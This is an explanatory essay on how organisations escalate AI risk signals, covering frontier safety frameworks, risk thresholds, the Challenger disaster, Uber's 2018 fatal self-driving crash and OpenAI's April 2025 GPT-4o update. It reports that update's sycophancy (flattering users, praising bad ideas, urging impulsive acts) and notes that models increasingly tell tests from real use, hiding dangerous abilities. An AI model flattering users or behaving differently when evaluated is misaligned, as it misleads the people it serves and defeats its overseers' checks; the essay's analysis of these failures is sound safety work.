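# How organisations turn AI risk signals into escalation and action

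## What turns a warning sign into a decision

Risk escalation is the process by which an organisation gets from a sign of danger, or risk signal, to a decision about it. In artificial intelligence, the organisation is usually a company that trains AI models or uses them in a product such as a car, a chat service or an office program. A risk signal is any observation suggesting that the system may cause harm, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, an automatic alert about a user's messages, or a tester's remark that something about the new model seems off. The decision is whether to release, delay, restrict or stop the system, and whoever may make it holds decision authority.

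Nuclear and aviation regulators have had written rules for acting on warning signs for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, began publishing theirs in 2023. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one. Twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which also found that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

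### From signal to action

Suppose a contractor testing an unreleased chat model finds that it will help a beginner get past a hard stage in growing a virus.

Somebody has to notice a warning sign, and here the contractor did. But many dangers produce no signal. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. Testers with limited access or resources also overlook faults, so finding none is weak evidence of safety. A miss is a real danger that either produced no signal or produced one that didn't lead to action.

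Then someone has to interpret the finding. The model may be dangerous, or the contractor, a trained virologist, may have supplied the missing know-how without realising it. A colleague who prefers the second explanation can quickly dismiss the finding. People make a similar mistake when they treat a low test score as an upper bound on what a system can do and so approve the system. A test of ability gives only a lower bound, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford expert meeting.

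The next step is to compare the finding with a threshold, a level set in advance above which stronger measures become necessary. If the company defined its threshold as a score on a multiple-choice exam, nobody can say whether one alarming conversation crosses it. If the company set no threshold for biology, it has nothing to compare a biology finding with.

A finding must still reach someone who can act on it. The route it takes from the person who notices it is called an escalation path, and each person along the way may settle the matter locally or pass on a milder version. The chipmaker NVIDIA bases the route on a risk score from one to five. At four, a business unit leader must approve the model, and at five, an independent committee must approve the risk assessment. Under such a rule, the person who assigns the score also decides who will hear about the risk.

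After a warning has been escalated, the default action is what happens if nobody makes a decision or the evidence stays unclear. Once a model has a launch date, the default is to launch it.

Finally, someone has to carry out the decision, usually by adding a safeguard. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as a filter on answers, a limit on who gets access, or tighter security around the model. This step can fail because nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that it remains unclear which safeguards suit which level of ability scored 1.13.

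### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company can use two kinds of threshold to decide when a warning sign requires action. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice towards a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. Older industries use risk thresholds. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collect these figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and argue that AI companies should use both kinds together.

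Their case for risk thresholds starts from the fact that a model's capability is only a proxy for harm. The damage also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly. It lets a company hold computer attacks and biological weapons to the same standard, measured in deaths or dollars, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may tolerate far more danger in one field than in another. It also commits the company in advance, because managers who have already set an acceptable level of risk will find it harder to change that level to fit a later estimate.

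The risk from AI is hard to estimate because AI has caused too few large accidents to calculate rates, and the worst cases are rare by nature. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A hard limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce a low number, and the uncertainty makes that easier to do. Tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain, but they don't measure risk directly.

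Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state the risk it will accept. It would then build a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and everyday decisions rest mainly on it. In a hypothetical example, a company will accept a rise of at most one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It judges that a model that explains textbook biology adds one in a million, and that a model that can coach a beginner through every stage of an attack adds one in 500. The capability threshold belongs somewhere between those two levels of ability, and the safeguards at that point must bring the added risk back within the limit.

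They would let a risk threshold inform a decision, but not settle it, while risk estimates remain poor. A breach might send the matter to the board or trigger more tests. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues tended to agree that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), while a strict rule against releasing any system above the threshold scored 0.00. The survey is only suggestive, because fewer than half of those invited took part and the questions assumed that thresholds are a good idea.

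Companies still base their thresholds on what a model is able to do. Bengio and colleagues found that frontier safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk threshold. Caputo and colleagues say this is because tests of ability are fairly simple to run and let companies avoid arguing about likelihoods. They think numerical thresholds could work soonest in computer security, where small attacks will probably come before large ones and a reporting system already exists to count them. They doubt anyone can yet quantify the severity of an AI system escaping human control, because the possible outcomes vary so widely.

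### When caution pays

Behind any threshold lies a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous and L the loss to expect if it is and nobody acts. Caution, say a delay or an added safeguard, costs C and removes a share e of that loss. Without caution the average loss is pL. With caution the organisation pays C and still faces the remainder, (1 − e)pL. Caution is the cheaper course when C + (1 − e)pL is less than pL, and that simplifies to:

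p > C / (eL)

Suppose a delay would cost $20 million, the harm from a dangerous system would be $2 billion, and safeguards would halve that harm. The safeguards would then prevent $1 billion of harm, so the threshold for delaying is 20 million divided by 1 billion, or 2%. If the chance of danger is above 2%, the company should delay, even if the system is very probably harmless.

Suppose the company now tests the system, and that 5% of systems like it are dangerous. The test raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and for 10% of the harmless ones (false alarms). Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, so an alarm raises p from 5% to about 30%. The other 865 systems pass, and 10 of those are dangerous, so a clean result lowers p to about 1.2%. The company should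 release after a clean result and delay after an alarm, even though about seven in ten alarms are false.

With a sensitivity of 50%, the test misses 25 of the 50 dangerous systems. Those 25 are among the 880 systems that pass, so the probability p that a passing system is dangerous is about 2.8%. That is above 2%, so caution is still worthwhile after a system passes.

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a clean result | Average cost per system if the company obeys the test |
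|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1.2% | $63 million |
| 50% | 21% | 2.8% | $77 million |

A company that never delayed a system as a precaution would lose $100 million per system on average, and one that always did would lose $70 million. Acting on the better test's results would lose less than either policy, but acting on the weaker test's results would lose more than always delaying. A test needs a sensitivity of about 65% for acting on its results to break even with always delaying.

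This is the reasoning behind a rule-out standard, which requires caution, even without an alarm, unless the danger has been shown to be absent. A clean result removes the need for caution only if it brings p below the line, which depends on how much the test misses. In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic, released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

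The standard suits cases in which delay costs much less than the loss it could prevent. If the delay cost $60 million instead of $20 million, the threshold for delaying would rise to 6% and the company could release without any test. Even the weaker test would become useful, because an alarm from it would justify a delay. Caution also has drawbacks that are hard to include in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

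The rule's weak point is its inputs, because the starting probability is itself an estimate. If one expert puts it at 5% and another at 10%, the clean result from the better test lowers the first estimate to 1.2% and the second to 2.4%. Under the same rule, the first expert would recommend release and the second would recommend delay. An organisation that wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing its expert. The remedies that Koessler and colleagues suggest include using outside assessors and dividing the estimate, so that different people judge the separate stages of a biological attack and none of them sees how their own figure affects the outcome.

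L raises a different problem, because whoever decides may not bear all of the loss. Suppose the company expects to pay only a tenth of that $2 billion, with other people bearing the rest. Its private line is then 20%, and it will release without a test where society would want a delay. If it expects to pay a twentieth, its line is 40%, and it will release even if the better test raises an alarm. The company can make these choices without miscalculating, which is why Koessler and colleagues say that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds. Of all the statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most strongly with the one that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43), and the warning about conflicts of interest was among those they agreed with most (1.54).

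The formula also gives one loss of $2 billion the same weight as a thousand losses of $2 million. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. When the number of possible deaths rises tenfold, the formula lowers the tolerable probability tenfold, while the Dutch nuclear limit falls a hundredfold. This extra strictness is easy to defend when the harm is irreversible.

### The burden of proof: Challenger, 1986

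When evidence stays inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. A rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Spaceflight provides the best-documented example of what happens when that burden shifts.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against burning gas. On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a conference call that evening, they advised NASA against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from most of the people on the call.

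Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he was asked to quantify his concerns and could not. He had photographs of soot that had blown past a seal on the coldest flight, and he had been trying since October to get test data on how the rubber behaved. Someone on the call objected that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by holding its position. Instead, its managers left the call for half an hour, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They came back, conceded that the data were inconclusive, and recommended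 launch. Challenger broke apart just over a minute into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

Lund explained to the Commission how he had come to change his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove the opposite: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." No one could have proved it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that five of the seals held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The decision rule requires only a probability of failure high enough to outweigh the drawbacks of waiting, and early that evening Thiokol was talking about waiting until noon or the afternoon.

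Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, thought the engineers were proposing a permanent new launch rule on the eve of a flight, which might ground the shuttle until April. Almost any doubt about the seals justifies delay if C is a few hours, but the doubt has to be stronger if C is three months. The two sides never settled which delay they were weighing.

The concern also did not reach the people with authority to decide on the launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to escalate it, although his deputy had advised him to alert Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager one level up. Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the spent boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said the matter belonged at his own level because no launch criterion covered the temperature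 of the joints. On the morning of the launch, an ice crew at the pad measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of one booster and did not report it, again because no criterion covered surface temperatures. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F advice.

Accounts differ on why so many people did not pursue the matter. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the idea of misconduct and called the launch a mistake. She told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that, after going through years of NASA documents, she came to speak only of "alleged" rule violations by managers. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety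 norm gradually become the norm. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers kept patching the O-ring problem, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

The Commission's evidence gives Vaughan's reading some support. Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the seals, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. His project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer appeared in the reports to Aldrich. Lund said he recognised the reversed burden of proof only several days after the call. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have fixed the problem, because honest people following the same habits would have launched too.

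### Three roles of a metric

A risk metric is a number that stands for a risk, such as a test score, an incident rate, or the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The same metric can play any of three roles, each identified by its own question.

- **Evidence:** is there a result that would change the decision?
- **Formality:** would the decision stay the same whatever the result?
- **Obstacle:** does the metric keep people from acting on a concern, either because a concern without a number gets no hearing or because a good number ends the discussion?

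In the worked example, the test with 80% sensitivity is evidence, since the company releases after one result and delays after the other. The 50% test can't change the decision, because both results leave p above the threshold for delaying. A sensible company therefore delays either way, which errs towards safety. If the company expects to bear only a twentieth of the damage, even the 80% test can't change its decision. This is worse, because the company will release whatever the result and can still publish the score.

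The demand for numbers hindered the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, because they had physical evidence and a clear judgement but no figure. The launch criteria caused a similar problem for the ice crew, since they included no limit to compare the crew's exact reading with.

A metric can also become an obstacle over time, even if nobody redesigns it. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues expected this to apply to AI thresholds (1.20). When a team trains and tunes a model until it passes a particular test, the score becomes less informative. It then gets in the way if managers answer a tester's doubts by pointing to it.

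When a company releases a model after a good test result, outsiders can't easily tell whether the test was a formality, because the company might have released the model whatever the result. They can tell when a result is bad, or when the company wrote down beforehand which result would stop the release. Caputo and colleagues want developers to commit in advance by sorting systems into tiers of expected harm and attaching a response to each tier before anyone runs the tests.

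## Uber's test cars in 2018: alarms held back and a manager's warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The technology is long out of date, but few AI failures have such a full public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data, its camera footage and many of the company's records. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

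### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It was travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 3.5 seconds of that detection would have stopped in time.

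The software had to predict where she was going. It sorted each object into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and worked out a likely path from the class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded those positions and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
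| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Only the predictions in the last two rows gave the car a reason to brake. Taken together, her positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

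The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### The one-second delay

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber called this delay action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up very rapidly. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way round it, while the operator had a chance to take over. But the car gave her no sound or light when the delay began, and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. She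 turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had built in the delay because of false alarms. Experimental software often detects hazards that aren't there, and a car that brakes violently for each of them endangers the traffic behind it. Uber had logged 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 25 of them, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the figures don't show how many followed sudden braking. The delay reduced false alarms but increased the number of real hazards the system missed, and Uber relied on the operator to catch those.

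The NTSB accepted that a short pause could be technically reasonable, but it was more critical of combining the pause with another rule. After the one-second pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car had about 22 metres left when the one-second delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Most of the chance to save her was lost in the previous four seconds, while the software kept discarding her tracking history.

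The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed course, the car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal.

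Uber had removed the delay by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. It also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, let the software brake hard even when that would only soften an impact, and worked with Volvo to keep the factory system on. It reported no rise in false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't prove that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

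### One operator instead of two

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and fitted a tablet that simplified the note-taking, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that Uber had given the remaining operator more to do and had removed someone who could spot a hazard or remind her of her duties.

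People are poor at watching a machine for failures, and they get worse when the machine rarely fails. Researchers call this automation complacency. As its software improves, a company can't assume that the people monitoring it will catch failures as reliably as before.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could check for phone use, but managers seldom looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber recorded only the checks that found an offence, so it couldn't tell whether those 18 came from 20 checks or 2,000, or how common phone use was.

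Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but the clean record was very weak evidence that she followed the rules, because hardly anyone was checking footage.

### The email of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test operations, emailed a warning of about 900 words to seven executives and lawyers. They included Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. The Information made the email public that December.

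Road.cc quotes the manager as saying that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the fleet should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles. He also wrote that several drivers seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that drivers were rarely fired for repeated infractions. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary, operators had to take control every one to three miles, and Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove along the sidewalk.

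Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller asked Uber to put the second person back in each car. He also advised cutting the fleet by up to 85% and halting tests after every accident, according to a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline.

Less is known about how Uber responded. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* repeats a Daily Mail report that none of the executives replied and that Miller left the company three days later. This account is second-hand, and The Week gives the wrong month for the email. When the email became public, Uber said that its team was focused on returning to the road safely and that an internal safety review had covered the points Miller raised (Fortune, 2018).

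Five days gave the executives little time to redesign the test programme, but pausing it would have been much quicker. Uber halted road tests in every city on 19 March, the day after Herzberg died.

Miller's figures are much higher than those in the company's crash log. Miller reported damage nearly every other day in February, or about 14 cases that month, while the 37 logged events average about two a month. The log probably covered only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller also counted damage done by people at the wheel. In 33 of the 37 logged events another vehicle struck the test car, and in only two the test car hit something itself. An executive who relied on the log would have thought that the cars drove carefully and other drivers were hitting them, whereas Miller's count suggested that operators were badly supervised.

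Neither number measured the chance of killing a pedestrian. The email was still useful evidence because it identified a weak safeguard and proposed a cheap fix.

### Who could have stopped the tests

The warning went directly to Meyhofer and his colleagues, who could have stopped the tests, but Uber had no settled way of dealing with warnings. The NTSB found that the unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety on the side, despite having no experience in safety management. This meant the person running the tests also had to judge whether they were too dangerous. The cars kept driving by default, and it's hard to see what number of crashes would have triggered a pause.

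Arizona could have stopped the tests too. Its governor suspended them eight days after the crash, but the state had never required Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had no safety standards for automated driving and only invited developers to send in safety reports. By late 2019, 16 developers had sent one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

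The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their automation complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It used "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages danger. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

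Prosecutors charged only the operator. The Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona said in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule, but she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the empty passenger seat.

When testing resumed, Uber confined it to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a safety department separate from the development teams and gave every employee the right to report a concern and request a halt to testing.

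Doubts remained inside the unit despite that right. The Information's Amir Efrati later reported that another manager had written directly to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, because "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". The complaint was largely about slow progress, as the car still struggled on simple routes after five years of work.

### What US companies must report now

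In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within 24 hours (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. NHTSA still treated it as current in a 2026 filing.

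The order covers prototypes, with or without a safety operator, and applies if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company now has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag went off. For automated vehicles, the same deadline applies to a crash after which any vehicle needs towing. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, criticised the regulator for dropping the towing criterion for driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge of the driving.

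Companies must include less serious crashes of automated vehicles in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that figure, a company must still report a crash if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a news story it hasn't verified. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

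Under these rules, Uber would have had to report Herzberg's death to the regulator within five days, and would also have had to report many of the 37 logged events. It would not have had to report phone use, held-back braking or operators' takeovers unless a crash followed. It also would not have had to report damage done while a person was driving with the software off, which probably made up much of Miller's count. The order doesn't require the safety plans that the NTSB wanted developers to submit before testing.

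Reported crashes can lead to action. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride responded that its incidents per mile had steadily declined. In August, it recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could make them change lanes without yielding.

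Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that federal officials are also working on rules for how automated vehicles must behave on the road. One proposal listed by the Office of Management and Budget would seek public comment on how to test these vehicles and which metrics could predict their safety before crashes occur.

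## GPT-4o in April 2025: good test scores against testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

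OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the test scores were good and the company went ahead. Most of what is known about that decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account published on 2 May. A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and adds details that the company left out.

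### How user approval entered the training

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains it to imitate a set of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, OpenAI's system rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

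The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, so only tests of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

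### The checks before release

The combined model went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation, judged by people who knew the Model Spec well | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
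| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and also how the model answered questions on subjects like suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test, a small trial with real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Positive |

A bad result in OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but mostly used those results to track progress. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Such a test was feasible. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

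The good offline scores therefore gave little information about this fault, but the user trial measured something that sycophancy affects.

### "Only the subjective flags"

OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update and tried a handful on users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of users who return each day or week had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

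Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disliked HH. One member said it heaped praise on users and tried too hard to prolong conversations. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because of positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. OpenAI's account does not name the person who decided.

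The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, the decision-makers had a specific warning, since the testers had named a fault that the company's own rules discouraged.

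Either way, OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days instead of launching it at once or shelving it. In that time, it could have given the old and new versions the same bad business plans and counted how often each one praised them. The company had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good post-mortem of a technical outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the vibe checks.

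### Why users' approval could not settle the question

A user trial is useful evidence of risk when the fault makes users unhappy. Ratings should fall if an update makes ChatGPT slower or worse at arithmetic, but they can rise if it makes ChatGPT more flattering.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of updates are too flattering, and that 80% of those do well in a user trial, compared with 60% of the others. A good trial result then raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10% to about 13%, so the result that reassured the company would, if anything, be a weak warning. Now suppose that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 10% of the others. Their unease alone raises the chance from 10% to 40%. Unease and a good trial result together raise it to 47%, provided the testers and the trial err independently.

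OpenAI's testers may have been less perceptive than that. The company could have checked by recording how often their earlier doubts had proved right, but its account mentions no such record. Without one, a tester's judgement looks weak next to a percentage, even when the percentage doesn't measure the fault. The trial's good result made it harder to act on the testers' doubts.

OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it in the trial. A model that had learned in training to win approval by flattery would pass that part of the trial by doing the same thing.

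Later experiments support the idea that people like sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Yet in the study's 2025 preprint, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one.

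People also choose sycophantic systems when they can compare them with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

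Approval doesn't always rise with flattery, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary AI with a deliberately objective version and two versions with different levels of sycophancy. The objective version scored lowest on respect, satisfaction and trust, but the ordinary version did about as well as the sycophantic ones. A trial comparing the ordinary version with a sycophantic one would probably have found no clear difference in these ratings. This problem is milder than OpenAI's, but the trial would still have missed the sycophancy.

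Return rates are also hard to interpret. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, because unhappy people may use it more. But OpenAI had a reason, months before HH, to be careful about treating more frequent use as a sign of a better model.

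### The case for releasing and watching

The defence of OpenAI's decision is that the fault showed up within days of real use and the company could reverse the update. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal data to act, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI argues that it can't anticipate every problem in testing, and that real use helps it find subtle ones such as changes in tone.

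This argument has some merit. Testers often have vague doubts, and a company that stopped for every one of them would hold back many harmless updates. A chatbot's tone is also easier to reverse than a car crash. But the argument holds only if users notice the harm and complain, and if withdrawing the update removes the harm.

Withdrawing the update removed only part of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The default model therefore still flattered users, though less obviously than the version the public had mocked.

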